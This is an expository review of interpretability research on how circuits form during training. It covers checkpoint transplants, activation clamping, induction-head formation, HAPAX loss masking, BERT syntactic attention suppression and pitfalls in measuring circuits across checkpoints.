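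This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism Llama already had. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that the activations were compatible, since the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information differently. But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves. These heads write directly to the output, and their activations already include any improvement in the heads before them, just as the later head's output did in the example with a and b. The gain from the position heads suggests that some of the improvement begins earlier. Transplanting the value fetchers' weights into Llama would show how much of the improvement comes from changes to the value fetchers themselves.

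Sun and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for instruction following. They replaced the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with the fine-tuned weights, then measured how much this restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. The weights with the largest effects were mainly in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the resulting signal. Activation patching alone would have drawn attention to the middle layers.

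Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar separation in a study of how post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) affects a model's ability to tell human from AI writing. In two models with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, only activations at the positions after the text, where the question appears in the prompt, transferred the change between checkpoints.

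### Late layers that depend on earlier changes

A transplant into the base model can also underestimate the effect of a change that works in combination with others. Suppose the output is the product of a and b, and training doubles both from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. Transplanting the new b into the base model, where a is still 1, adds 1 to the output, but transplanting it into a model where a is already 2 adds 2.

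Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this dependence by dividing a base model and its fine-tuned descendant at the same depth, typically about 60% of the way through. Let U be the activations coming out of the early layers and L the late layers, with subscripts B for base and D for descendant. Zhou ran both models until their preferred next tokens first differed, and defined Y as the logit of the descendant's token minus that of the base model's. The four combinations give

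Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of the new late layers on the base model's activations, and Δ_D is their effect on the descendant's. C is the same interaction that makes noising and denoising give different results in activation patching, except that the change comes from training instead of the prompt. If C is near zero, the new late layers work about equally well on both models' activations. If C is positive, they work better on activations from the descendant's early layers.

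On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, added 3.43 on base activations (Δ_B) and 3.28 on OpenMath2's own activations (Δ_D). This effect was large and hardly depended on what the earlier layers had learned. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the new late layers added an average of 0.76 on base activations and 2.44 on the descendant's. Seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the same prompts, had values of C from −0.54 to +2.20.

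A positive C could also arise if fine-tuning had only changed how the model encodes information, leaving the late layers unable to use the base model's activations. Zhou tested for the simplest such change, a rotation of the whole activation space. Correcting for it moved the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615, though more complicated mismatches remain possible. The measurements also come from points where the two models disagree, and the interaction was only 56% as large at other disagreements later in the same texts.

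The released models differ in too many ways to show what produces the dependence, so Zhou ran a controlled training experiment. Two sets of fine-tuned models learned to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One set received ordinary instructions and the other received made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Using codes instead of ordinary instructions increased C by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and C increased in all six pairs of runs. Zhou interprets this to mean that the base model's early layers already recognise an ordinary instruction but have to learn to interpret a code. Only the way of requesting the format differed between the two sets, so the experiment supports a causal claim about training.

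Dahiya and Blondin's results cover three of the four combinations for the suppressing head, leaving out the early head in the final model. Their test of replacing the mature head with its average output roughly approximates this missing case, because the early head does so little. By that estimate, the mature head contributes 2.66 in the final 160-million-parameter model and 1.60 in the early one, so it benefits from later changes elsewhere in the model. In the 410-million-parameter model, it contributes less in the final model (1.76) than in the early one (2.58), perhaps because other heads can partly replace it by the end of training.

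### Carrying a digit between checkpoints

Patching between two checkpoints reveals little if the patch doesn't work within either one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran into this problem when testing whether later post-training changes how a model represents the carry in addition. In 47 + 38, for example, the units sum to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens and makes the tens digit 8 instead of 7.

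Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, with the final version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. One checkpoint's early layers acted as the writer and the other's late layers as the reader, and Dalton also paired each checkpoint with itself. The patch replaced activations from just before the model worked out the chosen digit with activations from a problem with the opposite carry. Its effect was

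Δ_carry = m(opposite carry) − m(same input)

where m is the log probability of the digit that would be right with the opposite carry minus that of the actual digit. If later training had changed the code for carries, a writer and reader from the same checkpoint should work together better than a mixed pair.

Dalton chose a layer and a span of eight tokens using 16 problems, then tested that choice on 64 others. Patching within a single checkpoint had an average effect of −0.006 nats in the earlier checkpoint and −0.016 in the final one, and it never produced the full answer that the opposite carry should have given. A smaller set of 15 problem pairs, taken from the models' ordinary written working, showed effects of 0.21 to 0.38 nats in all four combinations of writer and reader. Matched pairs had no clear advantage, with an interaction of −0.025 nats and a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030.

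This gives no sign that the two checkpoints encode the carry differently, but it is only weak evidence that they encode it the same way. The patch had already failed the larger test, so it may never have isolated the carry. Dalton noted that the model might spread the carry over more tokens or layers, or encode it nonlinearly. Linear classifiers could predict the incoming carry from activations at the end of the prompt with 71% accuracy in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But moving activations along the direction the classifiers learned didn't control the answer either.

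Moving written reasoning between the checkpoints had a clearer effect. On 100 addition problems, the earlier checkpoint got 89% right after reading its own complete working and 96% after reading the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint got 91% right with the earlier checkpoint's working and 95% with its own. Both did better with the final checkpoint's working, and Dalton found no reliable difference in how much they improved. Text avoids the compatibility problem because both checkpoints read the same tokens, but the experiment can't show which internal components produced the better working.

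### From a successful transplant to a cause of learning

A successful transplant shows that the donor's weights are sufficient to produce some of the behaviour in a particular host, on the prompts tested. L8H9's final weights pass this test at step 2,000, but that doesn't show that changes in L8H9 caused the 160-million-parameter model to recover in the original run. The final weights include everything the head learned over another 141,000 steps, while the model's accuracy was back above chance soon after the floor. Transplanting the head from step 3,000 would be a closer test of what caused the recovery, although other heads also changed between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

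Showing that the head is sufficient also doesn't show that it is necessary. Replacing its output in the final 160-million-parameter model lowered the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still chose the right name 78% of the time. If training had prevented L8H9 from developing, another head might have performed the same function. The two GPT-2 runs suggest this, since they used different heads. Even a transplant that recovered the entire gap wouldn't explain why training gave the head those weights.

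Dahiya and Blondin acknowledged that they hadn't explained why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies names, or the order may come from the training data. They did find that data can determine whether the dip occurs. They trained small models on Wikipedia text, replacing 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the sequences with examples of the name task. With 5% or 15%, accuracy on unfamiliar names dropped below chance and then recovered in all three runs at each rate, reaching about 90% in the main runs. With 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first measurement after training began. Without any examples, the models never learned the task. Dahiya and Blondin measured only the models' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra examples made suppression develop earlier or copying develop later.

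## Intervening while the model is still learning

Ablation, patching and transplants all act on a checkpoint that ordinary training has produced. They can show which components the model was using at that point, but they give only correlational evidence about learning, because the intervention never affects a gradient and training continues from the unmodified weights.

Ablating part of a finished model can overstate or understate how much that part mattered for learning. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes how a structure could form early, stop being useful and become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. The model might have trained successfully without it. Conversely, a head that other components needed in order to develop may be dispensable by the end of training, so ablating it then would have no effect.

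Clamping tests learning more directly by fixing chosen activations at every training step while the rest of the model learns. The weights that would normally produce those activations get no gradient through them. If the rest of the model learns sooner under the clamp, the clamped part had been slowing it down.

### A small task with a sudden drop

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used clamping to study how induction heads form. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons. Their transformer had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP blocks.

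Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. With letters for images and numbers for labels, a sequence might be "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is 0. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise which label went with which image. It had to find the earlier A and copy the label after it, which is what an induction head does. The main experiments used 50 images and five labels.

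The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, reaching 50% accuracy, and stayed there for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the second-layer heads began to attend to the right label. The model also succeeded with new images and with pairs of labels it had never seen together.

Such plateaus are common when transformers learn algorithmic tasks. Gopalani and Hu (2025) found in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that small models often develop a partial solution during the plateau, much like the guess between two labels here. Meanwhile, the internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel.

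### Each head can learn the task alone

All eight second-layer heads showed some induction-like behaviour by the end of training. When Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, accuracy hardly changed, except that removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered it by about 1 percentage point. Judging by this test alone, seven of the eight heads would seem to do nothing.

The opposite test, which left only one head in the layer working, gave a different result. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and several other heads also did well alone. The seven weaker heads together reached about 98% without Head 3. Their contributions add up, so any one of them can be removed as long as the others remain.

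To test whether the model needed several heads to learn, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same initial weights with only one working head in the second layer, once for each of the eight heads. Every run learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it, which no ablation of the finished model could have shown.

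Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to emerge in the full model. The order of the other heads differed between the two settings. Head 1, for example, was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest alone. How quickly a head develops evidently depends on what the other heads have already learned.

### Five computations and how to clamp them

Singh and colleagues divided the work of an induction circuit into five computations:

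1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies information about that token into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the value, here the label, to the output.

The simplest way to give a model some of these computations from the start is to give it a trained first layer and hold those weights fixed. Singh and colleagues tried this with first layers from three trained models. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a model with the same initial weights than when it came from either of the other two. All three first layers performed the needed computations, but they wrote the results in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer's initial weights suited only one of them. Transplants between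 checkpoints have the same compatibility problem.

They therefore clamped activations instead, in a model whose only second-layer head was Head 3. To clamp matching, they set Head 3's attention to 1 on the right label and 0 everywhere else, so the model only had to learn to copy. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as those labels' output logits, so the model only had to learn to match.

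Clamping the first layer took two passes. The first pass gave the second layer "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A", as if perfect previous-token heads had already moved each token one place along, and saved the resulting attention pattern. The second pass applied that pattern to the original sequence so that the head could read the labels. This makes the task slightly easier than usual because the two kinds of information are no longer mixed in one vector.

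### Why interdependent parts learn slowly

If each part of a circuit is useless without the others, none of them gets a strong gradient until the others have started to form. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with three vectors, a, b and c, whose product has to match a target made from the vectors α, β and γ:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (αᵢβⱼγₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

The effect is easiest to see with three single numbers and a target of 1, so that L = ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, a grows at the speed

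bc(1 − abc)

This speed depends on b and c. If all three numbers start at 0.1, a grows at about 0.01 per unit of time. Fixing c at its final value of 1 raises the speed to about 0.1, and fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9.

| Still learning | Initial speed of a | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time until it reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.01 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| a and b | 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
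| a only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.6 |

When all three numbers are trained, the loss plateaus, falling by only a fifth in the first 8 units of time, and then drops suddenly, by more than half of its starting value in the next 1.2. When two are trained, the plateau is shorter. When only *a* is trained, the distance 1 − *a* shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so the loss falls exponentially from the start, with no plateau.

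The plateau occurs because the loss has a saddle point where a, b and c are all zero. The gradient vanishes there, although some directions lead downhill. Moving all three numbers a small distance ε from zero lowers the loss by only about ε³, compared with about ε² for two numbers. Training therefore takes longer to leave the saddle point when more parts depend on each other.

The example also shows how repairing a checkpoint differs from clamping. Suppose a researcher takes checkpoints from the ordinary run, sets b and c to 1 in each, and records the loss, which is then ½(1 − a)² and depends only on a. In that run, a grows slowly alongside b and c, and takes 8.0 units of time to reach 0.46. The repaired loss therefore has its own plateau and drop, and a appears slow to learn. When b and c are clamped from the start, a reaches 0.46 in 0.5 units.

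Singh and colleagues saw the same thing in the transformer. When they gave each checkpoint from ordinary training perfect attention and measured how well it copied, copying seemed to appear suddenly. But when they clamped perfect attention throughout training, the model learned to copy smoothly.

### Three subcircuits

| What they clamped | What the model still had to learn | Course of the loss |
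|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching in the second layer, and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer, and matching in the second | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
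| The first layer and copying | Matching in the second layer | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching in the second | Copying | Smooth exponential |

From these runs, Singh and colleagues concluded that three interacting subcircuits produce the sudden drop: the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying. Earlier research had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. Researchers often use attention to the previous token to track how an induction circuit is developing, but the second row shows that providing this attention ready-made hardly changed the course of learning.

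The evidence is strongest for copying, which the model learned smoothly when it had nothing else left to learn. It learned matching in the second layer almost as smoothly. None of the clamps left only the first layer's part to be learned, so the experiments don't show that the model would learn that smoothly too, only that the drop becomes much shorter when the first layer is already in place.

Clamping can also produce a circuit that ordinary training would not. When Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the model again learned smoothly. It copied both labels from the sequence, then subtracted the wrong one. With five labels, this mechanism didn't develop without the clamp. Fast learning under a clamp therefore shows that the remaining components can learn to solve the task, but researchers still have to check whether they solve it in the usual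 way.

### More images delay matching, more labels delay copying

Increasing the number of either images or labels delayed the sudden drop. The two delays looked alike in ordinary training curves. Singh and colleagues used clamps to find which subcircuit caused each delay.

When the model only had to learn to match, more images slowed learning but more labels didn't. When it only had to learn to copy, more labels slowed learning considerably but more images didn't. This makes sense, since matching requires telling the images apart and copying requires producing the labels as outputs. Clamping only the first layer couldn't separate the two causes, because more images and more labels both slowed learning in that run.

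This is the study's clearest causal result, because it links a property of the data to the part of the circuit that the property slows down. The division into subcircuits held for all five sets of initial weights tested. The effect of data was slightly less consistent, since some models learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They did not test this, and the three-part account may not carry over directly to language models. A previous-token head is useful in their task mainly as part of the induction circuit, but Şahin and colleagues point out that it has other uses in ordinary text, such as joining the tokens of a split word. A language model could therefore learn the first subcircuit before the other two, which would shorten the plateau.

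Clamping a large model also requires knowing the ideal activations, which are much easier to specify for "attend to the matching label" than for most of what a language model does. Compute is less of an obstacle. Singh and colleagues estimated that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a similar measurement on a checkpoint, but clamped runs can finish much sooner. They proposed combining clamping with path patching in future work.

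### Borrowed attention patterns for learning facts

Researchers can avoid specifying ideal activations by borrowing them from a model that has already learned the task. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this with attention patterns in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city, in sentences whose wording and order varied. They tested the model on each person's facts using wordings it had not seen for that person.

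The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individuals. It learned where each person was born only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the attention heads were the bottleneck. For the model to store the fact that a person was born in Shanghai, the error signal from the word "Shanghai" has to reach the person's name, where the MLP blocks can associate the two. The signal travels backwards through attention, so if the heads attend mostly to other words, little of it arrives and the model learns the fact very slowly.

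They tested this as follows:

1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints.
2. Start a new run with the same initial weights.
3. At every training step, give the same text to one of the reference checkpoints, and replace the new model's attention weights in every layer with the checkpoint's.
4. Train everything else in the new model, but block the gradient at the borrowed attention weights so that the reference model doesn't change.

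The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. When the patterns came from during the plateau, it learned faster with later ones. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were significantly worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to words such as "born in", which are all it needs to predict common birthplaces. This early focus hinders later learning, whereas an untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so at least some of the error signal reaches the name.

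This is strong evidence that attention patterns determine how fast the model learns facts in this setting. It also weakens the competing explanation that the plateau exists because a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that facts belong to individuals. The new model had seen no biographies before, yet it began to learn facts without a plateau when given late attention patterns.

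The experiment doesn't show which attention heads matter, because it replaced the patterns of all of them at once. The query and key matrices had no effect on the output and so could not learn, while the value and output matrices and the MLP blocks trained as usual. To narrow down which heads matter, Zucchet and colleagues looked at where the reference model attended. Attention from the answer's position to the name rose throughout the plateau, while the first-layer heads that gather the parts of a name formed within a few hundred steps. The researchers described this evidence as purely correlational. Replacing the patterns of one layer at a time would test whether the relationship is causal.

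Attention patterns are also easier to transfer to a new model than most activations. Attention weights refer to positions in the text, not directions in the residual stream, so the new model doesn't need to represent information the same way as the old one. This avoids the problem that Singh and colleagues had with fixed first layers.

The three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and also in a recurrent model without attention, so attention can't be the only source of such a plateau. Zucchet and colleagues used a single random seed for the attention experiment. They speculated that models trained on natural text also go through a plateau for each task, at points where forming a new circuit is the main obstacle. These plateaus might not be visible in the overall loss, because it averages over many tasks that a model learns at different times.

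### Language models that copied by another route

In language models, researchers have mostly tried to prevent a circuit from forming instead of providing one. Şahin and colleagues wanted to know whether a model needs strong induction heads to learn tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". They called these tasks abstractive. Their first attempts all failed to stop the model from copying:

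- They added a penalty for prefix-matching attention on sequences of repeated random tokens. The model avoided the pattern on those sequences but still used it on natural text.
- They applied the penalty to the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores fell on both natural and random text, but the model still copied by reading the information from a neighbouring position.
- They reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score went above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.
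- They also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads. Training got stuck, and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

About a third of the tokens in the training text complete a pair that has already occurred, so a model that can copy has a much lower loss. As long as that incentive remains, blocking one copying mechanism leads training to produce another. The second attempt would have seemed to work if only prefix-matching scores had been measured.

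### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues then changed the training loss. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out a token if it and the token before it have already occurred together in the same context. For example, if each word is one token and a passage contains "Mrs Potter" twice, the second "Potter" doesn't count toward the loss. The text stays the same, and later tokens can still attend to the excluded ones.

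The HAPAX experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 41.7 billion tokens with the Pythia architecture and settings. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

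The models might have copied less simply because they had fewer tokens to learn from. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens excluded at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. The HAPAX model's accuracy at that point was 13.3%.

Accuracy fell much less on abstractive tasks. Across 34 of them, it averaged 19.5% with HAPAX and 20.6% with ordinary training. The ordinary model got some answers right by copying them from the examples. When the researchers removed such cases, HAPAX scored higher, with 22.1% against 15.1%. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 30.3% and 18.4%. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

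The second comparison probably makes HAPAX look better than it is, because its training discourages copying as well as removing the reward for it. When a token repeats and the token after it still counts towards the loss, that next token must differ from those that followed earlier occurrences, so a model that copies there is always wrong. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, six in HAPAX lowered the logit of the repeated token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition helps on prompts whose answer never appears among the examples. On a sentiment task with this restriction, HAPAX scored 36.8% and the ordinary model 2.7%. Without the restriction, HAPAX scored 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%.

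The near tie on the standard tasks is therefore better evidence that models can learn abstractive tasks without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. It doesn't show that they can do so without any induction, since the HAPAX model kept about a third of the usual copying accuracy. A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, which removed 52.5% of the data from the loss and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. Its accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. Losing so much training signal may explain the drop, but Şahin and colleagues had no random-exclusion control for the stricter version, so some dependence on copying remains possible.

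Part of the remaining prefix matching may come from the initial weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from an ordinary model at step 5,000, when it contains information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five in the finished model.

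HAPAX removes the gradient from some predictions, while every weight still learns from the others. It doesn't fix any component, so it is less precise than clamping and can't show which component's absence mattered. But it keeps the architecture, data and model size of ordinary pretraining, so its result is much more likely to apply there.

### Adding examples of copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They added short sequences to the training data, each a run of 20 random tokens repeated once. These sequences came before half of the natural texts on average at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. As a control, other models got sequences with the second half reversed, and a third group got a mixture. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

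In models with 130 and 500 million parameters, the extra sequences led to induction heads in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads. The abstract's claim that the intervention "reliably increases induction-head activity" therefore doesn't fit the largest model well.

The extra sequences did not consistently improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models performed about the same. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. That version also predicted held-out text better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.1, compared with 14.9 when the extra sequences were included.

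Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the finished models and measured the relative change in performance on the simpler tasks.

| Training data | 130 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| With repeated sequences | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| With reversed sequences | −5.3% | −8.3% | −12.9% |
| With both | −19.2% | −12.5% | −8.7% |

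They concluded that ordinary training makes models depend more on a few induction heads, whereas extra copying practice spreads that dependence over more heads. The first part fits the results, although removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its performance by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The second part is less convincing because reversed sequences reduced dependence on a few heads about as much as repeated ones did, even though they don't exercise induction in the same way. Replacing natural text with any synthetic sequence may have this effect.

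This experiment tests the effect of changing the training data, not the role of a particular component, because Sabry and Belz held no part of the model fixed and cut no gradients. It does use natural text and realistic models, but they examined heads only at the final checkpoint, so they couldn't tell whether the extra sequences made induction heads form sooner.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

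Chen and colleagues also tried to change a circuit by changing the loss, but they targeted attention directly. They studied BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appears abruptly during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones.

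To find out whether the first change leads to the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss, and γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks used to fine-tune the models.

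| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. They also noted that these models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

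Unlike a clamp, the extra term adds a second objective that competes with the first, without fixing any activation or blocking any gradient. Some of the harm could come from restricting attention at all, and penalising attention between unrelated words would show how much. The model might also have passed grammatical information through a third word, much as Şahin and colleagues' penalised models copied from a neighbouring position.

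The timing results are harder to dismiss. Under suppression, the models learned an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models, and if they lifted it later, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. What the model had already learned therefore affected which structure could still form, which checkpoints from an ordinary run could not have shown.

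The practical benefit was small, since the advantage of brief suppression was no longer significant after longer training. The results may also be specific to BERT, which can attend to words on both sides. A decoder-only model can attend only to earlier words, so it has fewer grammatical neighbours to attend to and may have a different alternative when researchers suppress that attention.

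## Telling a real change in a circuit from a measurement error

Researchers who compare a circuit at two checkpoints are comparing two measurements, either of which can be wrong. If two searches of the same checkpoint find circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, then a similarity of 0.67 between different checkpoints is no evidence that the circuit's components changed. Conversely, a search that finds the same general-purpose components whatever the task will make two checkpoints look alike even when they do the task in different ways.

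### The measure and the replacement

Comparisons between checkpoints can be unfair even when they use the same measure of performance. Suppose a head always adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. At an early checkpoint, where the answer would otherwise have a probability of 1%, the head raises it to 2.7%. At a later one, where the probability would otherwise be 40%, the head raises it to 64%. The head's effect on the probability has grown almost fifteenfold, although its effect on the logit hasn't changed.

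In 2023, Zhang and Nanda showed how much such choices matter within a single finished model. They patched every head in GPT-2 small on the name task and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With swapped names as the corruption, they detected both negative name movers using logit difference, but only one using probability. With random noise instead, they detected a different set of heads, whichever measure they used. One duplicate-token head, L0H10, seemed to harm the model under noise, although it normally helps. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappeared, so the harmful effect probably came from the noise disrupting the head and doesn't show its normal function.

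The type of ablation seems to matter less for the overall course of training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) ablated each of the 16 heads in a two-layer attention-only model at checkpoints from a run of about 50,000 steps. They measured how much the loss rose under zero, mean and resampling ablation. For most heads, the three curves had much the same shape. The main exception was L1H3, which helps to close brackets and quotation marks. Its importance peaked early in training, but only under zero ablation. The model probably relied briefly on the constant part of the head's output, which mean and resampling ablation largely preserve. Someone who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the head gained a role and then partly lost it.

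The model had only about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks, so the agreement may not hold in larger models. Repeating the measurement with a second type of ablation takes little extra work, and a change that appears under only one type needs an explanation before it counts as turnover.

### Which prompts the search uses

Edges near the cut-off can enter or leave a circuit just because the researcher drew a new sample of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured this by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, running a circuit search on each set and calculating the overlap within each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this for the name, greater-than and agreement tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models.

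They attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. Suppose two components each add their activation to the model's score, with each contribution capped at 1, and both activations go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 3 on the clean one. Each component's true contribution is then 1. The first activation passes 1 after 58% of the way between the two prompts, and the second after only 11%. Each component's gradient is 1 until its activation passes 1, and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, so it gives the first component a score of 3 × 0.58 = 1.7 and the second a score of 3 × 0.11 = 0.3.

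Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives 1 for both components. Its circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG and overlapped at least as much across samples. Any method still has some sampling noise, which is likely to be worse with fewer prompts. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for the name task.

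Changing the wording of the prompts affects the measured circuit more than drawing a new sample of prompts does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Templates also affected the circuits for the other two tasks and the circuits in Pythia-160M.

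A circuit averaged over several templates mixes the circuits for each one. If a model learns to handle one template early and another late, the averaged circuit will change during training even if the circuit for each template stays the same. Searching for a circuit on each template separately avoids this. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. That is less of a problem for comparing checkpoints, which only requires using the same templates at each one.

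### When the model can barely do the task

Faithfulness is the fraction of the full model's gap between clean and corrupted prompts that a circuit recovers, so a fixed threshold allows only a small shortfall when that gap is small. At a late checkpoint where the logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, the gap is 6, and a circuit can fall short by 1.2 and still reach an 80% threshold. At an early checkpoint with values of 0.1 and −0.1, the gap is 0.2 and the allowed shortfall is only 0.04. Sampling error or a minor side effect of patching can easily exceed that, so a circuit may pass by chance or a relevant one may fail.

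The threshold also ignores whether the model is right. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M prefers the repeated name, with a logit difference of about −0.75. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, its value is about +0.75, and the gap is −1.5. A circuit with a logit difference of −0.45 has a faithfulness of

(−0.45 − 0.75) / (−1.5) = 0.8

and passes by reproducing the model's mistake. As the model moves from the wrong preference to the right one, the gap goes through zero, where faithfulness is undefined. A reported circuit from this period may have nothing to do with the one that later solves the task.

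Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect across individual prompts. Extremely poor scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was weak, not from failures of the circuit. It is therefore safer to report both the circuit's and the model's gaps in logits, and to compare circuits only once the model's gap is well above its sampling error.

Ablation has the same problem when accuracy is near chance. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed several tasks through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They defined the necessity of a circuit as

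(accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / ordinary accuracy

where the random set has as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. For most of training, the model was near chance on addition, science questions and a multiple-choice task about colours, so no ablation could lower its accuracy much. On the colour task, accuracy jumped from 38% to 98% in the final stage. Even then, removing the circuit made up of the top 10% of components did no more damage than removing random ones.

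On the name task, the necessity of a larger circuit was 50–70% for most of training and fell to 9–13% in the final stage. The fall could reflect a major reorganisation of the circuit, or the random components used for comparison could have become more important. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and removing even a few at random greatly reduces accuracy. Reporting separate accuracies for removing the circuit and removing random components would show which changed.

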